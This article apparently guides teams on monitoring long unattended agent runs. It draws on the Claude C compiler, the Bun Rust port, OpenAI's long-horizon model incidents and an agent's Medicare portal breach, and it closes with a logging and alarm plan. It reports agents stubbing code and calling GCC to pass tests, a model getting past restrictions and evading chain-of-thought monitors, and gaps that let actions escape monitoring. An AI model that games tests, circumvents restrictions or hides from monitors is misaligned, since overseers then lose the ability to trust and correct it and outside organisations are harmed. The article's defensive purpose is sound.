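Carlini also lists the compiler's defects. It couldn't build every project, and programs it compiled ran more slowly than those GCC compiled with all optimisation switched off. Its assembler and linker, which produce machine code and join it into one program, were still buggy. Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, the project's public page, advises against using the code because nobody has validated it for correctness.

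Users found more faults. According to harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), one reported within hours of the release that the page's first example, a program that prints a single line, didn't compile on a fresh copy of Fedora or Ubuntu. The compiler looked for standard header files in the wrong places. The agents' containers presumably had those files where the compiler expected them, so no test there could reveal the fault. A migration team can guard against this kind of fault by running the finished software once on a clean machine.

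The blog's build of Linux compiled all 2,844 C files without an error, then failed at linking with 40,784 undefined references. This doesn't necessarily contradict Carlini, because his demonstration used GCC's assembler and linker, while the blog's build apparently used Claude's assembler for the C files.

The version of SQLite built with Claude's compiler answered every query correctly but took 737 times as long as GCC's unoptimised build to run a benchmark (2 hours and 6 minutes, compared with 10.3 seconds). One query accounts for about 98% of that time, and without it the slowdown is roughly tenfold.

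The SQLite built with Claude's compiler almost certainly did different work on this query from the one built with GCC. GCC's version finished in 0.047 seconds, far too little time for a billion steps. The blog says that each step was several times slower and that the delay compounded over a billion steps, but if every step takes ten times as long, the whole query takes ten times as long, however many steps there are. Claude's compiler may have mistranslated the code that lets SQLite avoid the long search. If so, this was a serious fault in the compiler, and a test that checked only the answers would have missed it.

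Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, read the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026), he concludes that several design choices seem aimed at passing tests rather than solving the general problem, and he doubts that the compiler will work well on code outside its test suite. The project page lists a limitation that fits his description. C lets a programmer mark a variable as atomic so that two parts of a program can change it at the same time without interfering with each other, but Claude's compiler accepts the mark and ignores it. A program that counts payments with an atomic variable would compile and usually give the right total, but it could occasionally fail to count a payment.

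### Bun in eleven days

Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. Zig programmers must release memory themselves, and Bun's developers kept finding places where they had released it twice or not at all. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner thought three engineers would need about a year to translate the code into Rust by hand.

Sumner ran about 50 workflows in Claude Code over 11 days, from 3 to 14 May. In a typical workflow, one agent did a task, two others reviewed it and a fourth applied their corrections. At the peak, about 64 agents were working at once. Sumner was the only engineer supervising, and he spent most of those days reading the workflows' output. When he saw a recurring mistake, he had Claude change the workflow's instructions rather than fixing the code by hand. The port was therefore more closely supervised than Carlini's loop, though the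 agents did work alone at times. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the agents fixed compiler errors from midnight until 11:30 one morning while the team slept.

Sumner prepared carefully. He spent three hours with Claude on a guide to turning Zig patterns into Rust, then tried it on three files before starting on all 1,448. After that, each phase had something he could count:

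- The agents translated all 1,448 files, and at that point none of the new code worked.
- They fixed about 16,000 compiler errors.
- They got Bun's individual commands to start.
- They cut the number of failing test files from 972 to 23 in two days, then worked on the rest until the whole suite passed on six platforms.

The suite was written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the Zig and Rust versions. The old Bun could therefore serve as a trusted reference for the port, much as GCC did for the compiler. On Debian Linux, the suite made almost 1.39 million checks in 60,624 tests. Before merging the port into Bun's main code, Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any.

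The reviewing agents saw only the change, without its author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. In one case, they found code that compiled and looked plausible but would have released the same memory twice. Sumner also read much of the code alongside the original. He can't have read all 1,009,272 lines that the merge added, because that would take about 560 hours at two seconds a line, and the whole project lasted 264 hours.

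### The nineteen regressions

By 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, and the team had fixed them all. The first stable release came out on 20 August (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*), so that count excludes any regressions that users of the release found.

Many people had been running the new code before then without choosing to. Sumner says that Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since 17 June. Willison (2026) supports this claim, having found a Bun version number in his copy of Claude Code that was not yet public. A team that had pinned its Claude model but let Claude Code update itself that day began running its harness on the Rust version.

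Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Assertions check that a program is in the expected state. In Zig, Bun's assertion always ran the code inside it. The agents replaced it with Rust's `debug_assert!`, which is removed, along with the code inside it, from the version that users receive. One assertion contained the call that registered a file for live reloading, so live reloading broke for some projects. It still worked in the debug version, much as debugging tools could hide Anthropic's top-k fault of 2025.

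Elsewhere an agent had set the size of a block of memory to 64, where the original used up to 2,048. It added a comment calling the number a "stand-in" to be replaced later, but nobody replaced it. As a result, Bun could hold only 270,272 long file names instead of 8.4 million, and real projects reached that limit. Searching the comments for "stand-in" or "placeholder" would have found this in seconds.

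The smaller blocks also exposed an old error in the Zig code, which could write one place past the end of a list. The agents had copied the error into the port, so even a port that matches its reference perfectly will contain the reference's mistakes.

After the merge, the team began running Bun's parsers continuously on generated inputs, a method called fuzzing. By July it had run the parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. The existing test suite had passed throughout, so it presumably couldn't detect these faults.

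Tests are also a poor measure of how easy the code will be to maintain. Sumner says that anyone who understood the Zig code will understand the Rust version, because the translation follows it so closely. Prisma, which runs the port in its cloud service, found the new code easier to contribute to and more reliable under its own conditions. It added that the translated code still needed review and its unsafe parts needed auditing. About 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked `unsafe`, where the programmer must guarantee some of what the compiler would normally check.

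Carlini's evidence on this is less encouraging, because new features and fixes frequently broke working code towards the end of his project. The rate of such breakages is probably the best sign of maintainability that a team can collect during a run, since changes break things more often when code is hard to change safely.

### Raising the score without doing the work

When Sumner's target was to get every package to compile, some agents replaced functions that had errors with stubs, which compile but don't do the function's work. This lowered the error count but left the program incomplete. The agents also began writing long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and both habits stopped within a few hours.

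The agents building the C compiler also took a shortcut. To start on an ordinary PC, Linux needs a piece of 16-bit code that fits into 32 KB. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 KB, so the agents had it call GCC for that part, which Carlini describes as cheating. A test that checks only whether Linux starts wouldn't reveal the use of GCC. The compiler also ignores options it doesn't recognise, so build scripts written for GCC keep running. It accepts `-O2`, the option for optimised code, but harshanu.space got byte-for-byte identical programs with and without it.

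In the billing migration, an agent could get the tests to pass by deleting a failing test, marking it as skipped or hard-coding the expected total. To catch deleted and skipped tests, the company should track how many checks run as well as the pass rate. If the old code ran 4,000 checks and the new code passes all of 3,950, 50 are missing. To catch hard-coded totals, it needs to test the code on invoices the agent has never seen. It should also keep the tests where the agent can't edit them.

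An agent can neglect important work without using any trick, if other failures are easier to find. *XLA from the Trenches* reports that agents hunting for compiler bugs tended to pursue obvious crashes, and that the resulting minor fixes could use up all the available review time. Wrong results that cause no crash are usually more dangerous, both in a compiler and in billing software.

### What was visible during the runs

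| | C compiler | Bun |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | 16 | About 64 at the peak |
| Duration | Two weeks | 11 days |
| Tests passed | 99% in most compiler suites | The whole suite on six platforms |
| Commits | 3,982 in the public repository | 6,778 |
| Conflicts | Frequent merge conflicts; agents overwrote each other's kernel fixes | Agents disturbed each other's unfinished work within minutes |
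| Stalls | All agents stuck on the same kernel bug | Disk freezes; several crashes when the disk filled up |
| Cost at API prices | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 |

All of these could be measured without opening a trace, unlike the tool-call signals in Vanik's logs. The conflicts at Bun appeared about two minutes into the main run. Several agents were working in the same folder when one ran a Git command that sets unfinished changes aside and another ran one that discards them. Sumner banned both commands and divided the agents among four copies of the code.

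The number of commits, or saved changes, is a poor measure of progress when the type of work changes. Between noon and 1 p.m. on 4 May, Bun's agents made 3 commits that added 251,616 lines. Between 10 and 11 a.m. on 6 May, they made 695 commits that added 44,000 lines. The agents made more commits on 6 May because they had finished translating whole files and were correcting individual errors.

The commit count is more useful within a single phase. On the night of 6 May, the agents made 306 commits between 2 and 3 a.m., only 16 between 5 and 6, and none in the next two hours. After 9 a.m. they were making hundreds an hour again. Sumner blames the project's uneven timing on a slow disk, which a single file search could freeze for minutes. That doesn't obviously explain a two-hour gap, and the workflow may have been holding commits until the end of a stage. Still, a program monitoring the commit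 count could have alerted somebody by 6:30.

The port cost about $15,000 a day on average, roughly ten times the compiler's daily cost. Neither Carlini nor Sumner reports spending per day or per repaired test, so their accounts don't show whether progress became more expensive towards the end. If spending continues while the number of failing tests stays level, that is an obvious reason to stop the run and investigate, and a budget can enforce the stop.

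### Whether the model stayed fixed

Carlini's script specified the model on every pass, although the published version shows only `claude-opus-X-Y`. The project page attributes all the code to Opus 4.6. But harshanu.space had discussed Carlini's post by 8 February, so the two weeks of work must have begun in January, before Anthropic released the model. Part of the run therefore used a pre-release version, and Carlini doesn't say whether Anthropic changed it during the run. Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for "much of" the port and doesn't say which model did the rest.

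Changing the model midway would have made the measures of progress much harder to interpret. Suppose a new model had taken over when 400 of Bun's 972 failing test files remained, and repairs had then slowed down. The new model might have been worse, or the remaining failures might have been harder, as the last ones often are. Only a regression test of both models on the same errors could have distinguished these explanations. The tests of the finished programs would still have been valid, because they check whether a kernel starts, regardless of which model wrote the compiler.

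Carlini could have misread his late breakages in the same way. As far as he reports, he stayed with one model, so the growing size of the code was the natural explanation, and he responded with stricter checks on each commit. If he had upgraded that week, he would have reasonably suspected the new model and might have rolled it back needlessly. He was also using the project to compare models. Opus 4.5 had written a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and he wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 could write one that did. He couldn't have learned that from a compiler written half by each model.

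A team may also be forced to change models. Gergely writes that Fable was unavailable for a time that summer because of US export controls. If this had happened in May, Sumner would have had to wait or finish the port with another model. The test suite would have caught many of a weaker model's mistakes, but the reviewing agents would have been running on the new model too. Sumner had checked by hand that his original reviewers caught real discrepancies between the Zig and the Rust, and he would have had to repeat that check before trusting the new ones.

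## Failures that appeared only in long runs: OpenAI's internal model of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI paused internal use of a new model because, during long runs, the model had done things that the company's tests hadn't revealed. According to OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, the company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and had announced in May that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited internal use under monitoring, then paused access when it saw the failures. It wrote new tests from those failures, trained the model further and built a new monitor. Limited access resumed several weeks before the post appeared. OpenAI doesn't date the failures or the pause, so outsiders can't tell how long the failures went unnoticed.

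### Restrictions that worked because the model gave up

In the cases OpenAI describes, the model worked around technical restrictions to do things its users had not allowed, such as publishing results outside the company or trying to obtain other systems' private solutions. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they met such restrictions, so the restrictions had seemed stronger than they were.

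This is a problem for any team that upgrades the model and changes nothing else. The harness passed its tests with a model that gave up easily, which is little evidence of how well it will withstand one that keeps trying. A team that had pinned the earlier model would have kept its tendency to give up, along with its weaker performance on hard problems.

Short tests were unlikely to reveal the change. In one case the model took an hour to get past a restriction, so it would have passed a 30-minute test. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. In the billing migration, an agent might follow the rule "don't change the invoice tests" at 11 p.m. and break it at 5 a.m. OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions better and reports that it then stayed aligned through longer runs, but gives no figures.

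OpenAI quickly withdrew the results the model had published, but other researchers had already seen them, and six successive record-setting entries in a public contest cite them. A monitor that reports actions after they happen would have been too late to prevent this.

### Why checking each action isn't enough

Many safety controls check one action at a time. The harness blocks a forbidden command, asks the user about a sensitive one and lets the rest through. OpenAI objects that each action can look acceptable while the sequence produces a result the user would never have approved.

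The billing migration could go wrong like this without any bad intent. At step 300, the agent writes a test helper that compares two amounts of money, with an adjustable tolerance that defaults to zero. At step 900, an old record is off by a cent for a known reason, so the agent raises the default tolerance to one cent. At step 1,400, it tidies the invoice tests by making them all use the helper. A reviewer who saw only one of these edits would probably approve it. Together, they stop the invoice tests from detecting one-cent errors, which are the errors the company most needs them to catch.

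A monitor that reads the whole trace could connect the three edits, but it has much more to read. Suppose each step adds 500 tokens to the trace, and the monitor rereads everything so far at every check. Over *n* steps of *t* tokens each, with a check every *k* steps, it reads roughly

*t* × *n*² / (2*k*)

tokens. The cost grows with the square of the run's length, so a run twice as long costs four times as much to monitor at the same interval. For the migration's 2,000 steps over ten hours, the options compare as follows:

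| What the monitor reads | Tokens read in one night | Longest wait before a check |
|---|---|---|
| Each action alone, before it runs | 1 million | None |
| The whole trace so far, before every action | 1 billion | None |
| The whole trace so far, every 50 steps | About 20 million | 15 minutes |
| The whole trace, once, after the run | 1 million | 10 hours |

Prompt caching would make the rereading cheaper. A monitor could also keep a running summary instead of the full trace, but the monitor would then miss the problem at step 1,400 if the summary had left out the new tolerance from step 900. A sensible compromise is to run a lightweight check on each action before it executes and read the whole trace at intervals. Anthropic's internal monitoring similarly combines a check before each action with a later review.

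OpenAI already had a GPT-5.4 monitor for its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief Australia, the monitor reviewed interactions within 30 minutes of their completion, and OpenAI hoped to check actions before they were taken in the future. AiNews reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of agent runs in about five months and sent roughly 1,000 conversations with moderate-severity alerts to human reviewers. Many of those conversations came from deliberate tests by OpenAI's own staff. Half an hour is quick for a short coding task, but if an overnight migration counts as one interaction, the review comes only after the migration ends, so a mistake made at 10:30 p.m. could go unreported until after 8 a.m.

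The monitor that OpenAI built for the long-running model can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and resumes the work if the alarm was false. During an overnight run, nobody may be awake to do this. If the monitor checked the migration 40 times a night and each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm, it would needlessly stop the run on about a third of nights, and the work would wait until the engineer arrived. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since reduced the unnecessary interruptions, but it doesn't say how many there were.

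### What OpenAI's replay measured

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. It also reports having seen no serious circumvention since restoring access.

These results are encouraging, but they are too vague to show how well the monitor works. OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it replayed or what share of the bad actions the monitor caught before and after. If it replayed ten situations and catches rose from four to eight, for example, the exact McNemar test would give a *p* of at least 0.125, which is weak evidence of an improvement. The post also leaves out the monitor's false-alarm rate, cost and reaction time.

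Two things make the replay result harder to interpret. OpenAI notes that the model didn't always attempt the same bad action again, because of randomness and imperfect copies of the original situations. The post also doesn't say whether the replay used the original model or the retrained one. If it used the retrained one, the monitor may have faced easier cases.

The severity ratings also deserve some doubt. One action rated low-severity was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine, but it timed out and did no harm. In the billing migration, such a command could end the run at two in the morning, so a team should rate an action by what it could have done as well as by what it did.

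METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, have since reviewed part of OpenAI's monitoring. On 22 October they reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

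By then OpenAI had been through another pause, having stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had teams of agents attack its defences, repaired the faults they found and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out that agents could have found one with more effort.

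### Turning an incident into a permanent test

The most useful part of OpenAI's response for other teams is turning each failure into a test. Incidents reveal tasks that nobody thought to include in a fixed regression set. OpenAI says that when a model improved on tests derived from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in real use.

For the weakened invoice tests, the company would first save the code, container image, conversation and run record as they stood at step 299. It would then write a check on the outcome, such as whether a one-cent error in an invoice still makes a test fail. A check only for changes to the tolerance setting would miss an agent that weakened the tests in some other way. Finally, the company would run the old configuration several times from the saved point to learn how often the failure recurs, and run the revised configuration under the same conditions.

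The number of runs needed depends on how often the old configuration repeats the failure. If it does so 30% of the time, it takes nine clean runs in a row to reduce the chance that an unimproved agent passed by luck to below 5%. If it does so only 10% of the time, it takes 29. Each run has to cover about 1,100 steps, because the failure isn't complete until step 1,400. Starting at step 899 would more than halve that, but the adjustable tolerance would already be in place, so the test would cover only the last two edits.

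The monitor needs a separate test. Without running the agent again, the company can feed the monitor the recorded trace of the bad run and see whether it raises an alarm, and at which step. An alarm at step 950 would leave time to prevent the damage, while one at step 1,990 would mostly help the engineer repair it the next morning. The test should also include traces from good nights, because a monitor that flags every trace would pass a test that included only bad runs.

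A test stops being good evidence once the team has tuned the system to pass it. OpenAI used its incidents to write tests and improve the model, then judged the safeguards on situations in which the model had already misbehaved. Good results on those situations show that the known failures are less likely to get through again. To learn about unknown failures, a team could keep a few incidents out of all training and tuning, or vary the details of the incidents it tests. For example, a variant of the migration might let the agent weaken a test of dates instead of money.

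These tests should stay in the set after the fault is fixed, because the behaviour may return in a later model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, describes regression tests against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) that testers had found earlier.

### The Medicare portal: 83 days from breach to notice

Even a good monitor can't help with runs it doesn't cover. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patient records. The breach happened early on 19 June in eastern Australia. The dates below are Australian and come from government emails and messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

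| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
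| 19 September | The prime minister's office and other central bodies have been informed | 92 |

OpenAI must have had a record of the run from the start, because its staff later found the breach by searching old runs. No published account names anyone whose job was to read that record in June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company learned of the breach while reviewing training incidents, after the news that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Without that attack, the record of the Medicare breach might have gone unread for much longer.

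The portal may have had its own record of the agent's attempts. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, the portal had returned blocks telling the agent "no". If the server logged those blocks, a series of refusals followed by a successful request is an obvious pattern to look for. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's investigation would examine why government systems hadn't detected the breach.

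When OpenAI did report it, the email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The person responsible for that inbox checked it in a "daily sweep", but the email still waited almost 36 hours. Assigning someone to read reports helps only if they read them as often as the plan assumes.

The breach also shows that not having seen a problem is weak evidence that none exists. On 20 July, OpenAI wrote that it had observed no serious circumvention by its redeployed model. The Medicare breach had happened a month earlier, and apparently nobody at the company knew about it then. It is unclear from the accounts whether the same model was involved. By 23 October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents as a result of its review.

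Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that the company now monitors models in real time during training and tests. An alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said this had allowed the company to alert the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. That would be much faster than 83 days, but it is a single case, and it isn't clear whether the 48 hours began with the breach or with its discovery.

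In November the Australian government said it would require AI companies to report such incidents immediately. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) notes that the announcement set no deadlines or penalties and didn't define what counts as an out-of-control model. Such a rule could have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but it wouldn't have shortened the 54 days before that, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't detected.

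### The limits of reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor can read this text as well as the agent's actions, which can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. In one of OpenAI's incidents, the model openly wrote, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was working around a restriction, so anyone reading at the time would have known.

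A team can't count on the reasoning being this revealing. Some products return only a summary of it or none at all, as the dispute over Claude Code's logs showed, so a customer's monitor may have less to read than the provider's. Even the full text is useful only if it includes what matters. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents.

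The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, which reports "a substantial decrease" in how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought. OpenAI found that Astra had more control than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, over what it wrote in its chain of thought, and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes evaded the monitors in sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text.

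Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were concerned about Astra's use of looped Transformers. In this design, a model passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its work without writing anything down. The experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

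OpenAI replies that monitoring is one of several layers of protection, and that the main one is alignment, meaning training the model to behave as intended. It points out that the evasion results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. It also monitors all customer use of Astra with tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

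Extra layers help most when they fail independently. Suppose a model does something harmful in one run out of 1,000 and the monitor misses a tenth of those cases. Harm then goes unnoticed in one run out of 10,000. But if the model tends to write least about its plans in the harmful runs, the monitor might miss half of them, and harm would go unnoticed in one run out of 2,000.

Weaker monitoring can also make a new model look better than it is. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A monitor that caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour and 45% of Astra's would produce the same result if both models misbehaved equally often. OpenAI's other evaluations also favour Astra, so the improvement is probably real, but the overview doesn't report how much the flags depended on the chain of thought.

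A team that upgrades its agent could make the same mistake with its own alarms. If an alarm searches the reasoning for certain phrases and stops firing after the upgrade, the agent may have improved, or it may only have stopped writing those phrases. The team can find out which by running its incident tests on both versions and checking the outcomes directly. In the migration, the team would put a one-cent error into an invoice and see whether a test still fails, regardless of what the agent wrote about its edits.

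## A logging and alarm plan for one overnight run

The company schedules its billing migration for a Tuesday night, using Claude Code with Opus 4.8 pinned. Nobody will read the trace before 8 a.m. on Wednesday, so the company has to decide in advance what to record, which readings should stop the run and how to investigate any problem afterwards. The thresholds and prices here are examples, and another job would need different ones.

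### Writing the run record

The harness writes the run record before the first model call, so that the record survives even if the run crashes.

| Field | What the company records |
|---|---|
| Model requested | `claude-opus-4-8` |
| Models returned | Every model name in the responses, with the number of calls each one answered |
| API address | Where the requests go, including any intermediary |
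| Effort setting | High, sent explicitly with each request |
| Harness | The exact Claude Code version, with automatic updates off |
| Prompt | A hash of the system prompt and another of the engineer's instructions |
| Tools | Versions of the compiler, test runner and search command |
| Environment | The container image's digest, the lock file's hash, the starting commit and the copy of the test database |
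| Judge | Its model identifier, effort setting and a hash of its scoring prompt |
| Regression set | The commit that contains the tasks, and the date this configuration last passed them |

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a text or file, and it changes if even one character of the text changes. Different hashes show that a prompt has changed but not how, so the company also keeps the prompts in version control. Claude Code supplies most of its own system prompt, which can change with each version, so the company has to take that prompt from a recorded request. If the prompt includes the date, the program should remove that line before computing the hash, or the hash will change every night.

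Before the run starts, a program compares the new record with the record of the known-good version and blocks the run if any field has changed without approval. The check takes seconds and catches most accidental upgrades, but it can't detect a change in the provider's serving software.

### The trace format

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and a set of named values called attributes. Spans can contain other spans. In the migration, one `invoke_agent` span covers the whole run. Inside it, each step has a span for the model call and usually an `execute_tool` span for the tool call that follows.

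The most useful pair of attributes for checking a pin is `gen_ai.request.model`, the model the harness requested, and `gen_ai.response.model`, the model that responded. In an example from the database company Greptime (2026), `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` responds to a request for `gpt-4o`. An alarm on any unexpected name in the second attribute would reveal a moved alias or a fallback to another model, provided the API reports the new name. But OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, in a version from April 2026, recommends but does not require recording the response model, so compliant software can omit it. The name is also self-reported, so an intermediary can substitute a cheaper model and return the name of the expensive one.

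None of these attribute names is final. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, writes that the project moved its conventions for generative AI to a separate repository in June 2026. They still had the status "Development" there, and as of 21 August the repository had no official release. By late November, *Gen AI*, OpenTelemetry's old list of attributes, marked the current names as moved and `gen_ai.system` as deprecated in favour of `gen_ai.provider.name`. Older software may still use the earlier names by default, so an alarm that searches for only one name may find nothing and fail to go off. The company should store the version of the conventions with each trace and translate the names in one place.

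### What Claude Code exports

Claude Code has built-in telemetry, but the user has to turn it on. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, Claude Code can export metrics (running totals such as cost), events (one entry for each thing that happens) and, in beta, traces. Anthropic says its Agent SDK runs Claude Code as a child process, so a harness built with the SDK can export the same data.

| What the company wants to know | OpenTelemetry attribute | Claude Code's export |
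|---|---|---|
| Model requested | `gen_ai.request.model` | On the span for each model call |
| Model that answered | `gen_ai.response.model` | Not listed for that span; `final_model` for subagents |
| Effort setting | None in the official list | `effort`, on events and on the cost and token metrics |
| Input and output tokens | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | `input_tokens`, `output_tokens` |
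| Tokens spent on reasoning | `gen_ai.usage.reasoning.output_tokens` | None listed |
| Tool and its arguments | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Tool name; arguments off by default |
| Harness version | `gen_ai.agent.version` | `service.version` |
| Hash of the prompt | None | None |
| Judge's score | `gen_ai.evaluation.score.value` | None |

The gaps include several fields of the run record. Traceloop's *GenAI Semantic Conventions*, an extension to the standard, adds an attribute for effort, `gen_ai.request.reasoning_effort`. The event for each request may not show which model answered, because Anthropic describes its model field only as "model used" and doesn't say whether the value comes from the request or the response. To find out, the company can set `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` to save every complete request and response to disk, then read the model's name from the responses.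 The saved requests also contain the system prompt, which the company needs for its hash.

Claude Code always removes the model's reasoning from these files and doesn't export a separate count of reasoning tokens, so nobody could have used its telemetry to settle the dispute over whether Claude had begun to reason less in early 2026. Total output tokens are the best substitute because they include the reasoning. If output per call falls sharply on the same kind of work, the model may be reasoning less, or it may just be writing shorter messages.

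An update to the harness can also change the measurements. Before version 2.1.214, Claude Code overstated cost and token use when the usage data for a response arrived in several parts, as can happen behind some gateways. An affected company that upgraded might have seen its reported costs fall even though the agent was working as before. Anthropic leaves setting baselines and detecting anomalies to the customer's own monitoring software.

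### Twelve signals

The company watches twelve signals in four groups. Several count accepted files. A file is accepted when it compiles and passes tests that run outside the agent's container, where the agent can't edit them.

| Group | Signal | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive | Heartbeat, sent at every step | A crashed harness, a full disk, a lost connection | A loop that runs and achieves nothing |
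| Alive | Time since the last accepted file | An agent stuck on one problem | Files finished quickly and badly |
| Alive | No new request after an API error | A run that gave up when the API failed | A model that answers normally but worse |
| Spending | Output tokens per accepted file | Repeated work; possibly shorter reasoning | Mistakes that take no extra work |
| Spending | Cost per accepted file | A dearer model, growing conversations | A cheaper model that does worse work |
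| Spending | Share of input read from the cache | A harness that keeps altering the conversation | Faults that leave the conversation intact |
| Behaving | Identical tool calls in a row | An agent repeating a failed command | An agent that varies the command slightly each time |
| Behaving | Edits to files it hasn't read | Guessing | Code it has read and misunderstood |
| Behaving | Denied actions | Attempts to go beyond its permissions | Harmful actions that it has permission to take |
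| Succeeding | Recalculated past invoices | Wrong totals | Cases that no past invoice contains |
| Succeeding | Number of checks that ran | Deleted or skipped tests | Tests that run but no longer check much |
| Succeeding | Canary task, every hour | A change that affects all requests | A fault limited to the migration's own session |

No group is enough on its own. An agent that writes the wrong rounding rule into 300 files would look healthy in the first three groups because it would be running, spending little and behaving normally. Probably only the recalculated invoices would expose the error.

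The heartbeat goes to a program on another machine, which raises an alarm when the messages stop. The program has to allow for retries, because Claude Code logs an API error only once it gives up, which by default can take 11 attempts. A short outage therefore appears only as a gap in the messages. To distinguish a run that recovered from one that stalled, the program checks for a later request in the same session.

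Claude Code records every permission decision in one type of event and tool results in another, and a denied call never produces a result. A script that counts only results would therefore report no denials, even if the agent tried a forbidden command 50 times overnight.

Two of the behavioural signals depend on the arguments of each tool call, which Claude Code omits unless the company sets `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS`. Without this setting, the log shows that the agent edited a file but not which one. Even with it, Claude Code cuts each argument off at 512 characters. Two long edits that begin the same way could look like a repeated call, so the harness should compare hashes of the complete arguments.

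The calculation for the share of input read from the cache depends on whether the reported input count includes cached tokens. OpenTelemetry's count includes them, whereas Anthropic's API reports them separately. If a call reads 140,000 tokens from the cache and 2,000 new ones, the correct share is 140,000 out of 142,000, or about 99%. Dividing 140,000 by Anthropic's input count of 2,000 would give 7,000%.

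An agent may fail a canary task by chance. If a healthy system passes 95% of the time, at least one of ten hourly canaries fails on 40% of nights. Three or more fail on only 1.2% of nights, so the company sets the alarm to go off at three failures. In one night, this alarm has a 62% chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate to 70%, but only a 7% chance of detecting a fall to 90%.

### How often twelve alarms go off by mistake

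Suppose each signal gives a false alarm on 1% of nights, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm in a night is

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11.4%

Each signal's 1% chance of a false alarm has to cover the whole night. With twelve signals, about one night in nine would then have a false alarm. If the 1% applied to each hourly check instead, there would be 120 checks in ten hours, and 70% of nights would have a false alarm.

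How much to trust an alarm also depends on how often real faults occur. If one night in 50 has a serious fault and the alarms catch 80% of those, real alarms occur on 1.6% of nights and false ones on about 11%. Only one alarm in eight is then real, and after getting up for several false alarms, an engineer may well ignore a real one.

One remedy is to make every signal stricter. For the combined false-alarm rate to fall to 1%, each signal could raise a false alarm on only about one night in 1,200. The company can't set a threshold that precisely from a few dozen nights of data, and stricter signals would also miss more faults.

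A better remedy is to require two signals before stopping the run. If the signals were independent, two or more would give false alarms on the same night 0.6% of the time. If this rule still catches 60% of the real faults, about two in three stops would be for real faults. The signals aren't fully independent, though, because an agent that delegates its reading to subagents can trigger several behavioural signals at once with nothing wrong. The rate of false stops will therefore be higher than 0.6%.

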